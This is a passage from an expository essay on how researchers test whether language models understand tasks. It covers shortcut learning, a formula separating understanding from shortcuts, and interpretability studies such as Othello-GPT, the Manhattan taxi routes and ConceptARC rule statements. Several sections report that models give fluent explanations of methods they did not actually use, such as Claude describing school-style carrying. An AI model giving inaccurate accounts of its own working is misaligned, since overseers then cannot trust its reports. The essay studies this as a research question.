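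The probabilities a model assigns to sentences are still outputs, and they can reflect shortcuts as well as competence. A model might assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence because it contains more familiar phrases. Measuring probabilities removes the need to answer a prompt, but it doesn't rule out every shortcut. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities as a model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance, but adds that researchers disagree about whether this distinction is useful for AI at all. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) reports a result that fits the distinction. Training a base model to follow instructions improved its performance on language tasks without much changing its measured competence.

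The models Hu and Frank tested are now far behind the leading ones. If the trend they found continues, a question about grammar should no longer be much of an obstacle for the best systems. The form of a test can still matter for base models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites recent work on tests of whether a model can tell that someone's belief is false. A base model that can't reply in the required format may still show this ability in the probabilities it gives to different endings.

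### Two human-centred biases

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, criticise researchers for readily suspecting that a model has succeeded without competence but seldom asking whether it has failed despite having it. The paper defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids assuming that machines have knowledge as people do.

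"Auxiliary oversight" is a term for the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence. A competent system can also fail because a test makes extra demands or because the system has too little computation. One experimental model, which refines its internal state repeatedly before answering, had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Different processes inside a model can also interfere with each other. Small networks can learn a general method for clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2, and still get new sums wrong because answers they memorised earlier get in the way.

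Comparisons between people and language models are misleading when the two are tested under different conditions. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

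Researchers may also compare machines with an unrealistic picture of people, a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation" and discusses in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while ignoring people's slips. People also make systematic mistakes about things they know. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, note that early or smaller language models often gave the same answer. Since people who know the story make this mistake, it can't by itself show that a model doesn't know the story.

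The other bias Millière and Rathkopf identify, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that a model can't really be competent if it succeeds by a method humans don't use. They agree that a system which only looks up memorised sums isn't competent at addition. But a system with a general method of adding is competent, even if no person adds that way. They judge competence by whether the method works on new cases, which outside observers can test.

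### Separating the parts of a score

A simple formula shows how a score combines understanding with everything else. Suppose that a system either understands a given task or doesn't. Let *u* be the chance that it understands a randomly chosen task, *e* the chance that it succeeds at a task it understands, and *s* the chance that it succeeds at a task it doesn't understand, through a shortcut, luck or some other route. Then

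P(success) = u·e + (1 − u)·s

A test measures only the sum of *u·e*, which is success with understanding, and (1 − *u*)*·s*, which is success without it. If *e* and *s* are both 0.6, the score is 60% whatever *u* is, so a system that scores 60% could understand everything on the test or nothing.

The table gives an invented example of two agents with the same score.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
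| Chance of understanding a task (*u*) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Chance of executing it once understood (*e*) | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Chance of succeeding by another route (*s*) | 0.15 | 0.5125 |
| Score on the original test | 60% | 60% |
| Score with shortcuts removed (*s* = 0) | 58.5% | 19% |
| Score with a tool that raises *e* to 0.95 | 87% | 60% |

Agent A usually knows what to do but often carries it out badly. Agent B seldom knows what to do, but the test contains shortcuts that work about half the time. Removing the shortcuts lowers A's score by 1.5 percentage points and B's by 41. Adding a tool that helps an agent carry out its plans raises A's score by 27 points. The tool doesn't help B, which already carries out its plans as well as A does with the tool, and even perfect execution would raise B's score only to 61%.

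The formula also gives the chance that a system understood the task, given a single result. When A fails, that chance is 79% (0.9 × 0.35 ÷ 0.4), compared with 2.5% for B. When A succeeds, it is 97.5%, compared with only 32% for B. An observer who knows only that both score 60% can't tell which of these figures applies.

The formula treats understanding as all or nothing, but on Dennett's view it comes in degrees, so anyone who uses the formula has to decide how much counts. They also have to decide what counts as "another route", which they can't do from the numbers. A mechanistic chauvinist would count every success by a nonhuman method towards *s*, while Millière and Rathkopf would count it towards *u* if the method is general.

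### Four ways to estimate the parts

An investigator can estimate *u* by asking comprehension questions, such as what effect an action will have, and counting the correct answers. This method assumes that the answers reflect whatever guides the system's actions. It also assumes that the questions can't be answered through shortcuts and don't require abilities other than understanding. That second assumption is doubtful, since students sometimes chose the Newtonian answer on the Force Concept Inventory for a non-Newtonian reason. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of a keynote lecture from 2025, treats the rule a model states for its answers as only a first approximation to how it reached them.

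One can estimate *e* by giving the system a correct plan, as the engineer could with the invoice agent. This assumes that following someone else's plan is about as hard as following one's own, and that the plan leaves all of the execution to the system. It also assumes that the tasks a system fails to understand are no harder to execute than the ones it understands. If they are harder, and the system is given plans for every task, the estimate will be lower than *e*.

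Removing an input or output burden raises *e* and leaves *u* alone. For example, an investigator can provide a picture as text, accept an answer in any format or supply a calculator. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found that letting OpenAI's o3 model run Python code raised its score on grid puzzles in image form from 5.6% to 29.2%. If the investigator also measures *e* before and after the change, the result gives an estimate of understanding:

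u = rise in score ÷ rise in e

For Agent A this is 0.27 ÷ 0.30, or 0.9. The estimate is correct only if the change neither helps the system understand the task nor makes guessing easier. Replacing written answers with multiple choice usually makes guessing easier.

An investigator can test for shortcuts by changing surface features that should make no difference, such as names, colours, symbols or wording, and checking whether the score drops. This test fits the definition in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023), which says that the properties relevant to a task cause a competent system's performance and other properties don't affect it. If the change removes every shortcut, the drop equals (1 − *u*)*·s*. For Agent B the drop is 41 points, so *s* is 0.41 / 0.8 = 0.5125. The method also assumes that the change doesn't make the task harder to execute.

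That assumption is central to a dispute about analogies. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that the language model GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem, including some with strings of letters. For example, if "abc" changes to "abd", "pqrs" should change to "pqrt". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave GPT models and people a made-up alphabet with some letters reordered, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. In the formula's terms, they thought the change had lowered *s*.

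Webb and colleagues replied that it had lowered *e*. The new problems require counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people have to keep count too, but can look back at the printed alphabet. A model that can run code to count should recover most of its lost score if counting was the obstacle, but not if the models depended on the familiar alphabet.

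A researcher who has estimated *u*, *e* and *s* separately can put them into the formula and compare the result with the actual score. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

### Whether any failure can be excused

A claim that a model is competent is worthless if no failure could count against it. Someone who wants to defend a model can excuse any failure as a performance problem. If the model gets a puzzle wrong, they can blame the wording, then the time limit, then the lack of a tool, and never have to admit that it didn't understand.

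Defenders can avoid this if they name the obstacle before the next test and if removing it restores success. For example, language models became known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that software cuts words into chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" before a model receives them, so the model doesn't receive individual letters. They therefore compare the mistake to a limit of perception. By their explanation, a model should count correctly when given the letters one at a time. If it still miscounted, its defenders would have to give up that explanation.

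Explanations of this kind sometimes fail. Chimpanzees who grow up around people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar, so Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

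Firestone draws a similar conclusion about nine image-recognition networks that could barely learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. Poor vision couldn't explain their failure, and they chose between the same two answers as people. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network still did no better than chance after a million. Firestone allows that another test might still reveal the ability, but far fewer other explanations for the failure remain. His conclusion applies to those networks and not to the much more capable systems that came later.

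Settling such a question can take years. In 2007, researchers reported that infants who had watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down usually reached for the helper. In 2012, Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced at the top after being helped, and found that infants seemed to prefer whichever puppet was paired with bouncing. One of the original researchers replied that the new scenes might have hidden what the climber was trying to do, which would have been an obstacle to performance. In 2024, a replication of the original study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines* recounts this history and criticizes AI research for rarely having such exchanges.

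Even with both conditions in place, an aid can supply the competence being tested. Pfungst could have "restored" Hans's arithmetic by letting him see a questioner who knew the answer. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the cause of a failure lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes. If it does, the competence is missing; otherwise, the cause is an obstacle. Extra computing time is harder to classify. A model that needs a few more steps to finish an argument plausibly had the competence already, but one that tries every possible answer until a checker accepts one may not understand why that answer is right. Researchers should therefore limit what counts as "ideal conditions" by fixing the tools and the amount of computation before they test for competence.

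Konigsberg (2026) uses Block's table in *Beyond Behavior* to argue that behaviour alone can't show that a system understands, so better tests can't solve the problem. He is right about any single score, as Agents A and B illustrate. But the four test designs also use behaviour, and they can tell A from B because systems that work differently often respond differently when conditions change. Konigsberg's argument is much stronger for systems that respond alike to every change anyone can make.

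Some obstacles also remain no matter how the test is changed. In the networks that had learned clock arithmetic, rewording the sums would not have stopped memorised answers from interfering with the general method. Researchers found that method by examining the networks' internals, which Millière and Rathkopf consider the most direct way to learn whether an obstacle caused a failure.

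## Looking inside the system for understanding

Anyone who runs a language model can record every number it computes while producing an answer, which nobody can do with a brain. Some researchers conclude that examining the mechanism can settle questions about understanding that no test of behaviour can. Different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour, as Block argued with his lookup table, and two systems may get the same question wrong for unrelated reasons. Queloz and Beckmann hold that saying a model understands a task is a claim about its internal workings. If someone worked out which mechanisms produce the model's answers, the findings would justify trusting it.

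A language model consists of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one kind of information from the activations, such as the position of a game piece. In a causal intervention, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether its output changes as they predicted.

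### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both methods on a small model of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour long after a player has placed it, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

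The researchers trained an eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next square. They did not give it the rules or any information about the board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

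The researchers then trained probes to tell from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. A slightly more complex probe, a two-layer network, was wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer. This probe might have been working out the board from the moves itself, so they also trained it on the activations of an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, where it was wrong about roughly 26% of squares. The probe's accuracy therefore depended mostly on what Othello-GPT had learned in training.

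The linear probes had failed because they were trained to identify each disc as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the activations instead record whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and a linear probe can read that easily. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of the model. When a probe finds nothing, the activations may still contain the information in a form the probe wasn't trained to detect.

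To find out whether Othello-GPT used its record of the board, Li and colleagues changed the record. They gave the model part of a game and chose one square to change, for example from white to black. They then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported the new colour:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here x stands for the activations, L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. They repeated the adjustment at every later layer, because those layers also use activations from before the change and could restore the old colour. Once the model had finished, they compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If five moves were legal, they took its top five predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

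The intervention reduced the average number of errors in the predictions, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second set is more convincing because the model can't have learned from any game which moves are legal on such a board. The natural explanation is that the model works out legal moves from its record of the board.

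The probe alone would not have supported that conclusion. Even on the untrained network, its error rate was 26%, much lower than the 47% it would have got by always answering "empty". An untrained network's activations still contain information about the input moves, although the network makes no sensible use of it. A successful probe shows that information is available to a model, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention.

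### How Claude adds two numbers

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models adds two-digit numbers. They trained a second network to reproduce the model's computation using units that each tend to stand for one recognisable concept, and calculated how much each unit contributed to later ones.

Queloz and Beckmann describe how the model adds 36 and 59. One path through the model uses remembered associations between sums and answers to estimate the total at about 92. Another path uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Neither path could produce the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, the estimate can be off by almost 5 and the answer will still be correct.

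When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method works, but Claude didn't use it. A wrong answer might not reveal which method it used, either. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, and so would a model that combined a rough estimate of 88 with the correct final digit.

A pupil who can explain how to carry in addition normally does it that way, so teachers can treat a good explanation as evidence of how the pupil works. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that in a language model, doing a task and explaining it may depend on separate mechanisms. If so, an engineer who asks an agent why it deleted an invoice may get a good explanation of how to recognise duplicates, even though the model picked the invoice in some other way. The engineer can test the explanation, for instance by changing the supplier's name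 on one copy and seeing whether the agent still deletes it. Having a model write out its working before it answers may help, because it can then use what it has written, but it won't necessarily do so.

The finding shows that a model can fluently explain a correct method that isn't the one it used. It concerns one kind of sum, and it doesn't show how often a model's explanations are wrong.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

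Before 2024, researchers often took legal moves and successful probes as evidence that a model had a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that these tests can miss serious faults. They imagined a game in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that chose columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

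The main experiment used routes through Manhattan, based on data from real taxi rides, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed the origin, the destination and then the directions, such as north or northeast. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with street lengths slightly altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes. All three chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from their activations in more than 90% of cases. The model trained on shortest routes gave the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

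The researchers then tested whether the models' predictions were consistent with each other. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, the same onward directions are possible after both. Their "compression" score is the share of such cases in which the model accepts the same continuations after each route. If two routes lead to different situations, some continuations are possible after only one of them. A "distinction" score measures how many of these continuations the model identifies. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal turns chosen at random.

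| Routes used in training | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |
| (True map) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

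Even the model trained on random walks failed the compression test half the time. When the researchers reconstructed a map from 6,400 of its routes, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

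Large language models showed a similar pattern on logic puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people in three chairs when the clues determined where everyone sat. But its compression score was only 0.21, because when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the model trained on random wandering and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time when the taxi was there. They also changed the activations when the taxi was one turn away from its destination, so that they represented another intersection from which a different turn would reach the destination. In 200 such cases, the model chose the turn that was right for the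 new intersection 93% of the time. It never chose that turn without the change, and it chose it only 8% of the time when the researchers used randomly chosen intersections.

The model's mistakes came mainly from errors in tracking its location on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in a space too small to keep them fully separate, so activating one partly activates others. Vafa and colleagues' test trips typically started 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training. Late in a long trip, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakened, and the signal for a wrong one sometimes exceeded it. Beckmann and colleagues attribute most of the illegal turns that distorted the reconstructed map to this weak signal and the interference from other intersections.

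This explanation predicts that strengthening the correct signal should help, and it did. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. But the researchers had to supply the correct position after every move. The result shows that the map is usable when the position is right. Even then, a score of 0.69 leaves many failures.

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds up much better for the models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one model and 17.1% in the other. Both models represented the direction of the destination and used it to choose their turns. Together with whatever else they had learned about common routes, that seems to have been enough to find the shortest way almost every time without an accurate map of the city.

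The random-wandering model also illustrates the weakness of probes. A probe could predict each intersection's latitude and longitude from the model's activations almost perfectly, but the researchers had no evidence that the model used these coordinates for anything. The same method scored well above zero even on an untrained network.

### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts the positions of planets has learned the law of gravity. Kepler could predict orbits from geometric patterns, but Newton's laws explained those patterns and also applied to other problems. The researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect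 fit).

They then gave the model a small amount of extra training on a new task and looked at how it filled in the cases it hadn't seen. The idea is that a system extends a few examples according to whatever structure it has already learned. The force between a planet and its sun is a simple function of their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance between them, r:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where G is a constant. A model that had organised its knowledge around Newton's quantities should pick this up from a few examples. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest badly. The researchers also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws, all wrong. In one of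 them, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and on neither the distance nor the other mass. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

The orbit model therefore predicted accurately without the structure a physicist would expect, possibly because it did not need it. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a fixed path that Kepler's geometry describes. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, treats the cause of the failure as an open question. Vafa and colleagues mention that another group recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data in 2023, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. The data evidently contained enough information to recover the law, at least for a system that started with the right assumptions.

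When the same method was applied to Othello, a model that had learned to play legal moves was no better at learning new facts about the board than the same kind of network without any Othello training. A model can use its record of the board to choose legal moves but fail to use it for a new task, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier interventions. The record may also be incomplete. A probe that misreads 1.7% of squares gets about one of the 64 squares wrong on each board. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models to reconstruct the board, the models often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged, so they had learned enough of the board for their original task of playing legal moves.

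Extra training is an indirect test, because a model might contain a quantity but still not use it after training on a few examples. Vafa and colleagues prefer extra training to probes because a probe may decode several different descriptions of a situation from the same activations, without showing which one the model relies on.

### Many mechanisms of uneven quality

Queloz and Beckmann think people expect a model either to understand a subject or not because they imagine understanding as one thing in one place that produces all the related abilities. They compare a language model to a jury whose members are replaced every day. Each day's panel corresponds to a layer, and the notes it leaves correspond to the activations that the layer passes on. Each panel reads the notes on the table and adds its own. Some jurors are experts, and others count how often a name comes up in the evidence.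 No juror ever understands the whole case, but the jury has to give a single verdict on the last day.

Several experiments support the comparison. Researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a particular task on its own, and found several sets with little overlap. Other work found that some language models contain a mechanism that correctly judges whether an argument is logically valid, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the premises sound often override it. In a bracket-matching task, where reliable mechanisms also competed with unreliable ones, strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

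Queloz and Beckmann call a mechanism sound if its states correspond, and not by accident, to the things and relationships that matter for the task, and if it would reliably give correct results when used. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case if it has a sound mechanism, the case activates that mechanism, the model applies it to the right situation, and the mechanism determines the output. The taxi model had a sound map but sometimes applied it to the wrong intersection. The models that misjudged arguments had a sound mechanism that didn't determine the output.

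On this account, finding a shortcut inside a model doesn't prove that the model lacks understanding. Claude's rough estimate of 92 is a shortcut on its own, but it is part of a combination of mechanisms that adds correctly. Finding a sound mechanism idle doesn't prove a lack of understanding either, since another sound one may be producing the answer. Sometimes, though, a single mechanism serves many purposes. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 units for ordinary sums and for questions about months. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6, and later layers turn 14 into 2, for February.

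The account also partly answers the doctor's question of whether to trust a diagnosis. Researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it suggested asking about visual disturbances. Inside the model, the symptoms had activated a representation of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which in turn activated representations of its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia representation, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite, a sign of a rival diagnosis. Claude had evidently gone from the symptoms to a disease, and from the disease to another symptom. Queloz and Beckmann accept that this supports trust only in similar cases.

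*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) also looks for understanding in a system's internal organisation. On Freeborn's account, a system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, corresponds to the thing in a stable way and supports reliable predictions. A system that has only memorised its data understands nothing, and others understand to different degrees. The account treats each property separately, so it allows that the orbit model might understand where planets go without understanding the forces on them.

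Freeborn argues that neural networks often do understand in this sense, but that their understanding is "fractured", meaning that it is spread over fragments that each work locally and often doesn't use the variables a scientist would. Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "fractured" because it suggests that something has broken, whereas having many mechanisms can make a system more accurate and let one part take over when another fails. Each description fits some cases, since five incompatible laws of gravity are a defect, while Claude gets the sum right by using two paths. Freeborn leaves language models aside because he thinks we must first ask whether they understand language, and only then whether that gives them an understanding of the world.

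### Whether a world model is enough

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that even if interventions showed that a model had a perfect world model and used it every time, that would still fall short of human understanding. Their reason is that understanding doesn't consist in tracking objects and predicting how they change. They don't claim that AI can't understand.

The main example is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that stand up again after they fall. The input is 641 dominoes, and chains of other dominoes test whether 641 has any divisors besides 1 and itself. One domino would fall only if 641 had such a divisor, and it never falls. An observer who tracks every domino can explain this by saying that none of its neighbours fell. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, and no record of standing and fallen dominoes contains that fact.

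They make a similar point about mathematical proofs. A reader can check that each step follows from the last without seeing which step contains the key idea or why anyone would have thought of it. A physics student can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits, as in Niels Bohr's model of the atom, without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at particular frequencies.

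One reply is that a world model could include abstract facts, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if a world model can include anything, no failure of understanding could count against the theory. That is true if researchers add the abstract fact afterwards, but not if they name it in advance and test for it. They could probe a model of the domino computer for whether the input is prime, change that representation, and see whether the model's predictions about the dominoes change to match. The reply is less convincing for proofs, because it is hard to say what a probe for "seeing why this step is natural" should look for.

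The domino computer also poses a problem for Queloz and Beckmann. Its layout matches the steps of a test for primes, every input sets it going, and nothing else determines the result, so it seems to meet their conditions for understanding that one task. Yet few people would say that dominoes understand anything. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a system's understanding, which grows with the accuracy and generality of its mechanisms, from its hold, which is how reliably those mechanisms control what the system does. They could reply that the dominoes' understanding is extremely shallow, even though their hold is very firm.

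### How far the methods reach

Most of this evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards. Othello-GPT had eight layers, and the largest taxi models had 1.5 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, but much more capable models have replaced it. The method used to trace its diagnosis covers one answer at a time and only approximates the model's computation, leaving the rest as unexplained error.

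Queloz and Beckmann concede that the largest models are too complex to analyse completely. They argue that the small models prove that networks of this type can form sound mechanisms, and they cite research suggesting that larger networks tend, if anything, to generalise better. This makes it plausible that the largest models contain sound mechanisms for many tasks, but it doesn't show that such a mechanism produced any particular answer. Queloz and Beckmann therefore recommend studying one type of task at a time. Where nobody can examine a model's internals, they fall back on behavioural tests, such as unfamiliar cases and changes of wording that should or shouldn't affect the answer. AI companies increasingly include evidence from their models' internals in the reports they publish with new releases, though outsiders without access to a model's activations can't repeat the experiments.

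Besides size, another obstacle is knowing what to look for. Researchers could probe for the Othello board and the streets of Manhattan because they knew exactly what a correct representation would contain. Nobody has a complete list of the facts an agent should track while it tidies a company's accounts. An engineer can still probe for one of them, such as whether two invoices come from different suppliers, and then change the model's representation of it to see whether the agent treats the invoices differently.

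## Right answers reached by the wrong rule

Researchers call it shortcut learning when a system learns a rule that works on its training examples but isn't the rule it was meant to learn. If every photograph of a cow in a collection shows grass and no other photograph does, a program can label the whole collection correctly by looking for grass. The shortcut is hard to notice because any limited set of examples fits more than one rule. A test exposes the shortcut only if it includes a case where the rules give different answers, such as a cow on a beach.

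When researchers can't examine a model's internals, they can ask it to state its rule along with its answer. Beger and colleagues did this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023. ConceptARC is a simpler relative of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet created in 2019 as a test of humanlike general intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The set has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

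### One puzzle and the rules that fit it

In one ConceptARC puzzle, each demonstration turns a row of coloured cells into a single cell with the colour from the middle of the row. A human participant and OpenAI's o3 both gave that rule. The models received the colours as numbers from 0 to 9. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often in the row, sort them from smallest to largest, and return the second one (or the only one, if there was just one). This rule fits every demonstration and gave the correct answer for the new grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a very similar rule and was also correct.

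The two rules would give different answers for a row that read 8, 1, 4. The middle colour would be 1, but Claude's rule would sort the numbers into 1, 4, 8 and return 4. The numbers are arbitrary labels for colours, so repainting a row can change which position Claude's rule picks.

In another puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects from the grid. A human participant and Claude both gave this rule. Gemini proposed removing the two smallest shapes and using their colour numbers to break ties, which fits the demonstrations but produced the wrong grid. o3 proposed removing every shape of the smallest size, which doesn't fit the demonstrations. In the earlier puzzle, o3 found the intended rule and Claude missed it.

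### How often the models missed the intended rule

Beger and colleagues graded the rules by hand. They called a rule intended if it captured the concept behind the puzzle, unintended if it fitted the demonstrations without capturing that concept, and incorrect if it didn't fit the demonstrations. One researcher graded each rule and another reviewed it. As a check, four people separately graded 192 of the rules, and pairs of graders agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

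When the models received the puzzles as numbers, o3 produced the right grid for 75.6% of them, slightly more than people's 73%. But about 27% of o3's right grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people.

When the models received the puzzles as images, their scores fell sharply and the gap reversed. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. The table shows both measures as percentages of all 480 puzzles, and each model could run Python code. The intended-rule figures for number grids are calculated from shares that the researchers report separately for right and wrong grids.

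| Model and input | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, numbers | 75.6% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, numbers | 55.0% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, numbers | 60.4% | 46% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% |

On number grids, o3 scored 20 points higher than Claude but stated the intended rule no more often. Claude lost some of those points by giving the right grid in the wrong format, but counting those answers as correct would raise its score only to 59.2%.

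When given images, o3 produced the wrong grid in about half of the cases where it stated the intended rule. The researchers found visual errors, such as a misjudged grid size or a slightly misplaced object, in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. A low score on the images is therefore much weaker evidence that a model missed the rule than that it failed to see and redraw the grid correctly.

Unintended rules were most common in puzzles about shapes stacked on top of each other. With number grids, 71% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations for these puzzles were unintended. In one such puzzle, Claude identified the shape at the bottom of the stack by choosing the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That rule works when other shapes cover much of the bottom one, and it would have worked on every test grid for that puzzle. In a different puzzle, the answer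 was almost certainly a line along either the top or the right-hand side, so a model that noticed this would be right about half the time by guessing.

### How far the comparison with people holds

The 7% figure for people is less certain than it looks. The original experimenters collected no rules from people who produced the wrong grid, and Beger and colleagues could not grade about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. Excluding the ungraded rules raises the figure to about 9%.

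People also saw coloured images, while o3's 27% comes from number grids. Nobody has tested whether people given numbers would start sorting them too. Beger and colleagues reply that they are challenging other researchers who inferred from scores on number grids that the models reason with humanlike abstractions. That inference does fail for many of o3's answers, whatever people would do with numbers. But the study can't show how much of the difference between o3 and people comes from the puzzles' format.

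A model's stated rule can also vary between attempts. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, its rule received the same grade all three times on only 54–56% of the puzzles. The rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, but a rule that matches an answer may not be the one that produced it, as with Claude's account of carrying the 1.

The three models are well behind current ones. In a preliminary test of the newer GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". The model's accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on a public puzzle set called ARC-AGI-1, and from about 23% to 13–17% on a harder set. They think the model had become too dependent on the usual digits. Alternatively, grids of symbols may be harder for the model to keep track of, an explanation also raised in the dispute over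 made-up alphabets. Either way, GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without digits, so tricks with numbers can't explain most of its success there.

### Potemkin understanding

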